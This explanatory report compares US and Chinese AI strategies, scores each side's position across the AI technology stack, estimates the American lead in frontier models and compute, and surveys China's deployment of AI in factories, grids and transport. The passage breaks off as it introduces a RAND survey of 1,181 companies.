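# The US-China AI rivalry: frontier models, deployment at scale and the prospect of separate technology stacks

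## What is each country trying to achieve with AI?

The American and Chinese governments both regard AI as a source of wealth, military strength and influence abroad. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), China's 2017 national plan for AI aimed to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The current American strategy, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), opens with a statement by President Donald Trump that the country must achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

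Politicians usually call the AI rivalry between the US and China a race. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model in January 2025, Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, object that the preoccupation with who is winning leaves basic questions unasked. Those questions surely include what the race is for.

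Much of the attention goes to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training it on data. Training a frontier model and running it for millions of users takes a great deal of processing power, or compute. Compute comes from AI chips such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend, which are processors built for AI calculations. Companies install these chips in data centres, sometimes hundreds of thousands at a time.

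In the United States, OpenAI (maker of the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) develop the leading models. Nvidia designs the most important AI chips, which the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet pay for much of the data-centre construction. More companies compete in China. Alibaba (Qwen), ByteDance (Doubao) and Tencent are large internet companies with AI divisions, while DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu AI (GLM) are younger companies that specialise in AI. Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier of AI chips.

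Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, usually for free. Most top American models are closed, and customers use them through a subscription or pay-per-use access to the developer's servers.

### Two bets, and where they overlap

Several analysts think the United States and China are competing for different things. JPMorganChase's Center for Geopolitics describes two theories of how the competition ends. According to the center, the United States is betting that frontier capability will become a strategic advantage nobody can overcome. China is betting on diffusion, which means spreading AI through its economy until it is in ordinary use, and on building AI into physical systems.

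Kyle Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, put a similar case to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026. Chan, who works at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. They want a general-purpose technology that improves manufacturing, health care, research and government services. In Chan's account, Chinese companies are running several races at once:

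- In the race for efficiency, they look for ways to get more out of limited compute. Many of their models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text, and some store those parameters as less precise numbers, which saves memory.
- In the race for adoption, they give models away so that developers everywhere will build on them.
- In the race for physical integration, they put AI into cars, phones, drones and robots, where China's electronics factories give them an advantage.

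A third version comes from the research firm Rhodium Group. Its report *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) argues that cheap Chinese models, together with Chinese network equipment and devices, could make China the default supplier of physical AI, especially in developing countries that want to industrialise. Physical AI senses and acts in the material world through robots, vehicles and other machines. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, also sees China as seeking dominance through foreign adoption.

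Chinese companies' focus on cheap models seems to be partly a choice and partly a result of having fewer chips and less money. If the chip shortage were the only cause, the strategy might change as soon as the shortage eased. US export controls, which require a government licence for sales of advanced chips, limit what Chinese developers can buy. Chinese developers also have less to spend. Chan compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. But the Chinese government's interest in using AI across industry goes back to the 2017 plan, five years before the main chip controls. And when the US government relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, the Chinese government limited imports of the chip to protect domestic chipmakers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. It would probably have let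 the chips in if it wanted frontier models above everything else.

The contrast fits the Chinese government better than it fits Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that "Our destination is AGI," according to South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025). ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* examines minutes of an investor meeting, which leaked in July 2026. In them, Liang calls AGI the "main quest", shows little interest in consumers and says that the company once considered closing its consumer products. He also expects the physical side to solve itself later, once AI systems can improve themselves, which is close to the reverse of the strategy that Chan describes. The minutes deserve some caution because Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, describe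 the comments only as "widely attributed" to Liang. However, he also named AGI as the goal in the 2024 interview, which is on the record.

In the same month, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, announced a "Touch High" plan to staff that put AGI research ahead of short-term sales. "Anything short of the summit is failure," Tang wrote in a memo quoted in The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists the priorities as long tasks, autonomous agents, models that train themselves and safety governance, a list that could also have come from an American laboratory.

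Chan's claim about policymakers is also somewhat too strong. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* identifies this as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, but notes that "explore" is a cautious verb. The reference takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages, according to *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. Most of the plan's AI policy concerns use, and German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* reads it as prioritising broad deployment of practical applications. AI Plus, the government's 2025 programme for spreading AI through the economy, has the same emphasis.

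Official thinking in China may be shifting, however. In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws at scale. Goujon and colleagues argue that Mythos undermined the view that "good enough" models would suffice, because Chinese organisations cannot fix flaws that only an American model can find.

American policy promotes the use of AI as well as the development of frontier models. Arnold & Porter's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's guide to the White House strategy, describes a programme for deployment at home and adoption of American systems abroad. McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* highlights measures for industries that might otherwise be slow to adopt AI, such as health care, energy and agriculture. The government also runs an export programme that organises American companies to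 sell chips, cloud services and models abroad as one package, with diplomatic and financial support.

The two countries' aims differ in emphasis, and this shows most clearly in spending. Goujon and colleagues estimate that American AI companies spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025.

### The eight layers of the AI stack

AI depends on a set of technologies known as the AI stack, which runs from minerals and energy through chips, cloud and models to devices and applications. Goujon and colleagues divide the stack into eight layers and score each side's position in them.

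The bottom layer consists of critical raw materials and the magnets and batteries made from them. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals. The next layer is energy, meaning the electricity available for data centres. The semiconductor layer covers the machines and materials for making chips, and the chips themselves, including the older types that control motors and sensors. Cloud infrastructure consists of data centres whose owners rent out compute. The connectivity layer, above AI models, covers mobile-network radios, the equipment that carries traffic between cities, and undersea cables. Connected devices include phones, personal computers, drones, electric vehicles and industrial robots. The top layer consists of applications and services such as business software, social media and AI products.

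The scores run from 0 (dependent) to 4 (dominant). "Partners" means the other members of what the study calls the G7+: Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan, the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

| Layer | United States | Partners | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
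| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity infrastructure | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

On its own, the United States is clearly ahead of China in only two rows, cloud infrastructure and applications. Adding its partners' scores turns a near-tie in semiconductors into a lead of 3.2 to 0.6, and a deficit in connectivity into a lead of 2.3 to 1.7. Much of the American position in AI is therefore shared with allies and depends on Taiwanese, South Korean, Japanese and Dutch companies.

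For most products, Goujon and colleagues take each side's share of world production, normally by place of manufacture, and convert it to a 0 to 4 scale. Their worked example implies that the score is four times the share, so 86% becomes 3.4 and 51% becomes 2.0. They then average the scores for ten kinds of chipmaking machine, from lithography (100% of supply) to batch cleaning (72%), which gives the G7+ as a whole 3.5 for chipmaking machines. Its score for the whole semiconductor layer is 3.2, the mean of that figure and its scores for materials (3.7), older-generation chips (2.0), leading-edge chips (3.6) and memory (3.1).

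That calculation does not measure product quality. Chip design is not among the five components, so a chip that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan adds to Taiwan's share, which is why the American semiconductor score looks so low. A simple average also gives a cleaning machine the same weight as a lithography machine, although the lack of the most advanced lithography machines holds Chinese chipmakers back far more. China's energy score of 1.6 has a similar problem, because it appears to rest on a forecast that by 2030 the country will have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres running American hardware. Chinese AI systems need about 2.5 times as much power for the same computing, and the study's adjustment for this lowers the equivalent to about 110 gigawatts.

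AI models are the main exception to the production rule, because reliable market shares do not exist for them yet. The study instead combines capability tests with downloads of open-weight models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Chinese developers accounted for 41% of those downloads in 2025 and American developers for 31%, but these figures exclude paying users of closed models. The near-tie of 2.7 to 2.5 therefore combines an American lead of some months at the frontier with a Chinese lead in downloads, and should not be read as equal capability.

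The comparison also depends on which layers are included. Goujon and colleagues, who want the US government to build a coalition with its partners, say openly that the usual focus on chips, cloud and models makes the United States look stronger than it is. Adding minerals and devices makes China look stronger. Including them seems reasonable for anyone interested in robots and factories, but it means we learn little from counting the layers each side "wins". Scores also vary within a single row. China scores 3.8 for drones, while the G7+ leads by 2.5 to 1.3 in industrial robots.

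### Four meanings of "separate stacks"

The table shows who supplies what, but not whether the American and Chinese technology stacks are separating. People who say they are can mean at least four different things.

Separate technology stacks may mean only that the two countries buy from different suppliers. Goujon and colleagues write that the Chinese government reportedly told the country's telecoms operators to reserve more than 90% of their 5G equipment purchases for Huawei and ZTE. But 5G is an international standard, and a foreign visitor's phone can still connect to a Chinese network. Market shares are the right evidence for this kind of separation, but they reveal very little about other kinds.

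A stronger claim is that changing suppliers is too difficult. Programmers have written most AI software to use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's software platform, so moving to another chip means rewriting and retuning code. But Chan reports that Huawei's Ascend 950PR is more compatible with CUDA, which makes switching easier for Chinese developers. Switching between models is already easy. The American cryptocurrency company Coinbase sends its engineers' requests to Chinese open-weight models by default, and can keep American frontier models for planning.

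Two parts are technically incompatible if, as built, they do not work together at all. For example, Chinese regulators have set aside large blocks of very high radio frequencies for mobile networks, with factories and ports in mind. A robot whose radio covered only those frequencies could not join a factory network elsewhere that used different ones. Engineers can often solve such problems, in this case with a radio that covers both ranges, and the incompatibility then only adds to the cost of switching.

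Finally, the law may forbid a combination that would work technically. An American model would run as well on a server in Shanghai as on one in Seattle, but the Chinese government blocks American models from operating in the country, as JPMorganChase notes. US rules ban sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Governments can also suspend such rules quickly. In October 2025 China's commerce ministry announced a licensing requirement for magnets made anywhere in the world that contain as little as 0.1% of certain Chinese rare earths, then postponed it for a year as part of a trade truce with the United States.

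Legal bans can lead to the other kinds of separation. Chan argues that export controls have pushed Chinese laboratories to work with the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon on adapting hardware and software to each other, in a process that excludes American technology. If this continues long enough, lifting the controls would not by itself bring the laboratories back to American chips.

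## How far ahead is the United States in frontier models?

The best American models are probably four to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Published estimates span a wider range, mostly because analysts use different tests and look at different periods. The American lead in compute is much larger. The United States has roughly seven to nine times China's total, and the gap seems to be growing.

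### Turning test scores into months

Analysts usually measure the US lead as the time between a Chinese model's release and that of the first American model to score at least as high on the same tests. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scores 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is compiled by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's o3 had passed 145 in April of that year, so Kimi K2 Thinking was nearly seven months behind. Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the top of the index in that period was American.

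The ECI combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A plain average would mislead, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and most models have results for only some of them. Epoch uses item response theory instead, a method from educational testing. It assumes that each model has a single capability *c*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *d* and a slope *s*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

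1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores rise with capability. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the known scores together. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's version of the index. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, has a difficulty slightly below 130 on that version, so the older model Claude 3 Opus should score just under 50%. It actually scored 50.4%.

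The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so one point equals about 26 days of progress. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from 142.8 to 147.0. That range alone covers three and a half months of progress, so estimates of the US lead are rough.

Scores also rise in jumps as new models are released, and a Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an American one, so scaling01 gives the lag as a range. On the ECI, Moonshot's Kimi K3 of July 2026 falls between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which puts it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The blogger calculated K3's score from early benchmark results because Epoch had not yet published one.

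These figures are all backward-looking. Estimating how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's best American model requires a forecast. scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese scores and found that it would reach the estimated level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after that model's announcement. The estimated gap can therefore be five months or 11, depending on the definition.

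### Why the estimates differ

Two people who know the Chinese technology industry well give very different estimates of the American lead, and neither explains how he reached his. The analyst Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months in *America and China*, a Hoover Institution essay from November 2026. Alvin Graylin puts it at two to three months, down from an earlier 12 to 14, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written for the Asia Society in spring 2026.

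The British government's AI Security Institute tracks how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the latest results. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, comparisons of open and closed models are a fair substitute for comparisons of the United States and China, though they leave out closed Chinese models.

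| Source | Gap in months | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 on average (4 to 14) | Chinese and American models on the ECI since 2023 |
| Epoch AI | 4 on average | Open-weight and closed models on the ECI since January 2026 |
| scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 | Kimi K3 on the ECI, July 2026 |
| scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 |
| AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 | Open-weight and closed models at hacking, July 2026 |
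| Hoover Institution (Wang) | 6 to 9 | No method given, November 2026 |
| Graylin | 2 to 3 | No method given, spring 2026 |

The two rows for Kimi K3 are the most useful, because they concern the same model in the same week. Changing the index roughly triples the gap. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gives 58% of its index's weight to short programming problems and to tasks in which the model acts as an agent. K3 is good at both but much weaker at mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. scaling01 treats the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a measure of general capability, which seems fair. A company choosing a model for office work might reasonably look at the Artificial Analysis index, but that index is a poor guide to which country will first automate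 scientific research.

Graylin's figure is close to the 2.9 months that scaling01 gets by comparing the two countries' trends on the Artificial Analysis index. Graylin also relies on scores, pointing to Chinese models that came within a few percent of American ones on release. But a small difference in scores may take weeks or a year to make up, depending on how hard the remaining questions are. The same problem affects the most quoted figure of 2026, the 2.7% difference in score between the top American and Chinese models in Stanford University's AI Index, which Caixin Global (2026) summarised as near parity.

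A gap in months can also be misleading. Epoch estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. At the usual 14 points a year, an 8-point gain would take about seven months, so the closed models must have been improving faster than usual. The open-weight models were only a few months behind even though the closed models' lead in points was growing.

### What the scores leave out

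Counting from release dates ignores models a company has built but not yet released. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, four months before customers could use it. If we counted from the announcement, Kimi K2 Thinking would be more than ten months behind instead of seven. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety testing, which could hide another month or so of their lead.

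Developers can also choose tests on which their models do well, or train their models for the well-known ones. Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent. None tested hacking, biology or long documents, and scaling01 found no serious test of mathematics among them.

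Most benchmarks don't account for how much computing a model uses, so two models can get the same score even if one needs much more. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, and scaling01 reports that it needs more reasoning text than American models to reach an answer. But Graylin notes that Chinese developers charge about a tenth of American prices, so their models may still be better value for customers.

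Short tests are also a poor guide to reliability on long tasks. One measure of that reliability is a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. scaling01 estimates that time horizons for software tasks double about every four months. If both countries follow that trend, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks half as long, and one eight months behind can handle tasks a quarter as long. That may matter a good deal to a company that wants to hand over a whole day's work.

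Government testers have covered one of the gaps in Moonshot's list. In July 2026 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested K3's hacking ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark that gives the model a software flaw and requires it to build a working attack. K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. That puts K3 far behind the frontier on this benchmark, although it looked six weeks behind on one index.

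Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October 2026 and did much better. The AI Security Institute tested it on new cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that the model tries to break into. On three of them it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June. Neither model completed the hardest range. The four months between the two releases fit the institute's July estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. But Anthropic already has a more capable model than Mythos 5, and the institute judges that the gap has broadly held since July.

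These results also bear out Goujon and colleagues' August forecast that China would have a Mythos-level model within months. In hacking, at least, China reached that level sooner than scaling01's trend for general capability would suggest.

Forecasts of full parity have been less accurate. In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) said that China would likely match American models that year. At the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 152 on the ECI and DeepSeek-V3.2 just under 145. RAND's main point, that comparing models distracts from the more important American advantage in total compute, has held up better.

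### The compute gap

Spending on data centres gives the simplest comparison. Goujon and colleagues estimate that American AI companies outspent Chinese ones by ten to one in 2025. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. Alibaba's plan comes to less than $18 billion a year, about a ninth of that average.

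Spending is only a proxy for computing capacity, because prices differ and new data centres take time to build, but estimates of capacity itself show a similar gap. Wang says the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) uses a ratio of nine to one.

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the calculation, which divides a chip's peak number of operations per second by the H100's. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, and Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 each count as about 2.5. A count of chips would treat a 910C and a B300 as equal, although the B300 is more than three times as fast. A national total that included ordinary servers would be an even worse measure of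 AI computing power. Peak speed is also an imperfect measure, since memory, networking and software determine how much of it a laboratory can use.

#### What satellites show at Horinger

Chinese companies publish little about their data centres, so outsiders have to estimate. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI did this for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest in China.

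Cottier and Bye began with satellite images of the cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units indicate how much power the computers inside can draw. One part of the site had too few cooling towers for modern AI chips, so they left it out. The remaining four buildings could supply their computers with 286 megawatts. Water vapour above one cooling tower and coloured smears around moving fans suggested that buildings were in use, and Cottier and Bye estimate that three of the four are running.

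Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were probably in the buildings, assuming that a chip goes into service four months after its sale. They estimated that the three running buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Even the top of the uncertainty interval for Horinger would be only about 12% of Colossus 2. Choosing a different Chinese site would not change the comparison much, because Cottier and Bye searched for larger ones and found two that probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it. They expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

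We can't work out China's total from one site. But the size of the largest sites also matters, because a developer training a very large model usually wants its chips close together.

#### Why electricity is not the main limit

China has far more room to expand its electricity supply. According to Wang, it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, while the United States has added about 200. Some might expect this to make up for worse chips, since a company with plenty of power can run more of them.

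Goujon and colleagues forecast that China will have enough power for 280 gigawatts of data centres in 2030. Because Chinese chips are less efficient, that power would support as much computing as 112 gigawatts of American hardware (280 ÷ 2.5). That is still an enormous amount, since the largest American data centres are only now reaching about one gigawatt. Inefficient chips cancel out more than half of China's electricity advantage, but what remains is far more than Chinese companies can use soon.

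They would need enough chips to fill those data centres. Horinger's three running buildings hold about 113,000 chips and can supply about 215 megawatts, if the site's 286 megawatts are split evenly among its four buildings. At that ratio, 280 gigawatts would take nearly 150 million Ascend chips. Huawei had sold about 1.5 million 910B and 910C chips by the end of March 2026, based on Cottier and Bye's figures. Future chips will be faster and draw more power each, so fewer would be needed, but a shortfall of this size leaves little doubt that chips are the limit. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. In the United States and its partner countries, by contrast, energy is the core constraint on new data centres, according to Goujon and colleagues.

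#### What scarce compute does to a laboratory

Leading Chinese developers have repeatedly named a shortage of compute as a main obstacle to competing at the frontier, according to Goujon and colleagues, who cite DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng among others.

A shortage of compute limits the size of the models Chinese developers can train and serve. K3 is the largest open-weight model of its time at 2.8 trillion parameters, but scaling01 reports rumours that Mythos has about 10 trillion and says that several American companies are working on models of that size. The shortage also slows research, because developers have to test new ideas by running experiments, and Parrack points out that more compute lets a laboratory run more of them at once. Finally, it makes hiring harder. Wang writes that many Chinese researchers move to the United States for access to compute as well as for higher pay.

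### How Chinese developers have kept up

American companies' spending advantage doubled between 2022–23 and 2025, yet the AI Security Institute's estimate of how far Chinese models lag at hacking fell by a few months. The gap should have grown if compute alone determined the quality of models, so Chinese developers have evidently found ways around part of their compute shortage.

Some of these are real technical improvements. Chan describes DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which reduces the computing and memory a model needs to relate each piece of a text to the others. Zhipu has also adopted it, and Moonshot has developed a different method that lets a model handle up to a million tokens, or pieces of text, at much lower cost. But these methods do not give China a lasting advantage, because Chinese laboratories usually publish them and an American company can then use them on several times as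 many chips.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work. This saves much of the trial and error of finding out how to produce good answers. Anthropic has reported several times that it traced large distillation campaigns to Chinese laboratories.

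Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has helped. The blogger scaling01 looked for signs of it in benchmark scores and found that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, even though their developers had less compute. The blogger admits that this is weak evidence, because following is easier than leading, developers may have trained for the index, and the two fastest Chinese laboratories may just have been lucky.

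Graylin thinks that Americans make too much of distillation. He notes that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, and that American laboratories distil their own models and one another's. K3's results offer him some support. It beat every American model, including Fable 5, on a benchmark for designing web pages, which a model that had only copied its rivals probably would not do. But Graylin's figures show that Chinese researchers are capable, which few people dispute, and are not evidence of how far behind Chinese models would be without American outputs to learn from.

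I am not confident how much each method contributed to the catch-up, but a laboratory cannot distill a model it cannot query. It can follow released models closely and still be well behind unreleased ones, which would help explain why Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier without passing it.

Chinese companies also rent AI chips in foreign data centres and buy smuggled ones, so a count of data centres in China understates the computing power available to its laboratories by an uncertain amount. Goujon and colleagues regard smuggling, foreign rental and distillation as partial solutions that new American rules could restrict.

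The compute gap may also take time to show up in models. Companies are still turning the data centres they paid for in 2025 into working capacity, and will then need months to train models on it. Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run, but he has changed his mind over the past year, mainly because the compute gap keeps widening. He expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones.

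## How widely is China deploying AI in factories and infrastructure?

China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots and makes nearly all of its humanoid robots. Chinese AI developers are also much more likely than American ones to work on factories, vehicles and power. It is far less clear how many Chinese factories routinely use AI, because most published figures count plans, products or shipments.

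### The government's targets

Under AI Plus, the State Council, China's cabinet, instructs every province and ministry to promote AI in six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation (*Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, 2025). "Industry" includes farming and services as well as manufacturing.

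The State Council promises more public money for AI deployment, without naming a sum, and wants state investment funds to invest for the long term and share more of the risk. It also plans national test centres where companies can try out AI applications, a national network for sharing compute, and clearer rules on who owns data. It encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects.

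China's official targets call for AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) and "new generation smart terminal devices" to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Goujon and colleagues date the 90% target to 2029, apparently by mistake.

Goujon and colleagues also call the targets vague and hard to quantify. The State Council does not explain what the percentages measure. They could refer to people who own an AI device, devices sold in a year or companies that use an agent. The council's examples of smart devices include cars, phones, computers, robots, home appliances and wearables, which people replace at very different rates.

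Suppose people keep their phones for three years and buy the same number each year. If AI phones make up none of the sales in the first year, 30% in the second and 70% in the third, the government could report 70% penetration while only a third of the phones in use had AI. Some of the owners of those AI phones would never open the assistant. Because the definition is so loose, officials will probably be able to report success whatever happens in factories.

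The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other agencies published a more specific plan in January 2026. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) sets these targets for 2027:

- three to five general-purpose models in deep use across manufacturing
- 1,000 industrial agents
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical applications for other companies to copy
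- 1,000 "benchmark" companies that serve as examples

Large state-owned companies should go first and offer their factories as test sites for AI. The ministry encourages local governments to give companies vouchers for compute and models. It also promotes "all-in-one machines", servers sold with a Chinese model already installed.

Progress on these targets is easier to measure than penetration. But a ministry can meet a target of 500 typical applications by selecting 500 examples, and none of the targets covers output per worker, defects or energy use.

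The five-year plan of March 2026 also makes "embodied AI", which means much the same as physical AI, a target industry, according to Brookings.

### Putting AI into a factory

MIIT's plan comes with a guide for manufacturers. The guide is advice, not a record of what factories have done, but it gives a good idea of how much work comes before a model is useful. A factory that makes metal parts, for example, might want to use cameras to find the defective ones.

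The factory first has to replace or upgrade machines that cannot send or receive data, which the ministry calls "dumb" equipment. In this case it needs cameras above the conveyor belt, a small computer beside the line and a network connecting them to the factory's other systems.

Employees then collect data by photographing parts and marking the defects, but a well-run factory produces few defects to learn from. The ministry recommends starting with a model that already recognises images and fine-tuning it, or training it further, on a small set of labelled defects. A model that schedules production instead learns from the line's past records, and one that predicts breakdowns may learn from the sound of the machines.

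Training takes a lot of compute for a short time, so the ministry suggests renting that compute from a cloud provider. The finished model has to check each part before it moves down the belt, which leaves no time to send pictures to a distant data centre, so the factory runs a smaller version on a computer beside the line.

The ministry also wants companies to choose measures of success in advance. For inspection, these include the share of defects that the system misses and the share of good parts that it wrongly rejects. Even when error rates are small, most of the rejected parts can be good. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 parts a day, of which 100 are defective, and the system catches 95% of the defects but wrongly rejects 2% of the good parts. It will reject 95 defective parts and 198 good ones each day, and the factory will have to recheck them or throw the good ones away too.

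After a trial on the production line, engineers connect the model to the software that runs the factory, so that a machine can remove a flagged part or stop the belt. Staff need to learn when to overrule the system. Both plans call for more AI training, and MIIT wants universities to produce people who understand both manufacturing and AI. The factory also has to keep checking the model's accuracy, since a new product or a change in lighting can reduce it.

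The ministry advises companies to start by using AI in management and product design, then bring it into testing and production in phases. A manufacturer could therefore adopt AI and count towards a national target without changing its production line.

A convincing case study would compare defects, output or energy use before and after the factory introduced AI. It would also account for other changes made at the same time, such as the new machines that companies often buy when they install AI. Otherwise, improvements from a new production line could be credited to the camera system installed with it. In its guide, MIIT tells companies to measure such effects, but its 2027 targets can be met even if no company publishes the results.

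### Power grids and transport

AI in infrastructure is even harder to observe from outside. MIIT wants power companies to use AI for maintenance. Engineers usually service equipment on a fixed schedule, which wastes money on healthy machines and misses some that are about to fail. Instead, sensors would record how a generator or transformer behaves, a model would compare the readings with the history of similar equipment, and engineers would service the machines that seemed likely to fail.

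China has a separate official plan for energy. Its goal for 2027 is a "preliminary innovation system" for combining energy and AI, as translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Like many of the manufacturing targets, this goal concerns institutions rather than grid performance.

AI deployment is more visible in transport. Brookings reports that the robotaxi services of Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai are expanding quickly across cities in several parts of the world, and that delivery drones and driverless delivery vehicles are becoming commonplace in Shenzhen and Shanghai. The number of cities does not indicate how many journeys the vehicles make or how often a remote operator has to step in.

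Brookings says many people regard the American companies Waymo and Tesla as the world leaders in self-driving. A few companies do most of the work on self-driving in the United States, while many companies share it in China.

### What 1,181 companies work on

For *AI Development in the United States and China*, published on 17 August 2026, RAND set out to find every company in either country that develops AI itself. Its researchers wanted a broader picture because they thought most claims about the two AI industries rested on a handful of famous companies and on government plans (introduction, reprinted by CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026) in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*).

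Huxiu's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the study, describes how the researchers selected companies. They started with 26,629 companies that employed machine-learning engineers, published AI papers, held AI patents or appeared in model rankings. Using a language model to sort them, they kept only for-profit companies that had headquarters in the United States or China and trained or developed their own models. They excluded any company if the language model's explanation for including it contained a word such as "possibly" or "seems". This left 743 American and 438 Chinese companies.

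In both countries, 19% of the companies build foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. Most of the rest make products for a particular use, and the Chinese and American companies differ much more in what those uses are. The table gives RAND's percentages and approximate company counts calculated from them.

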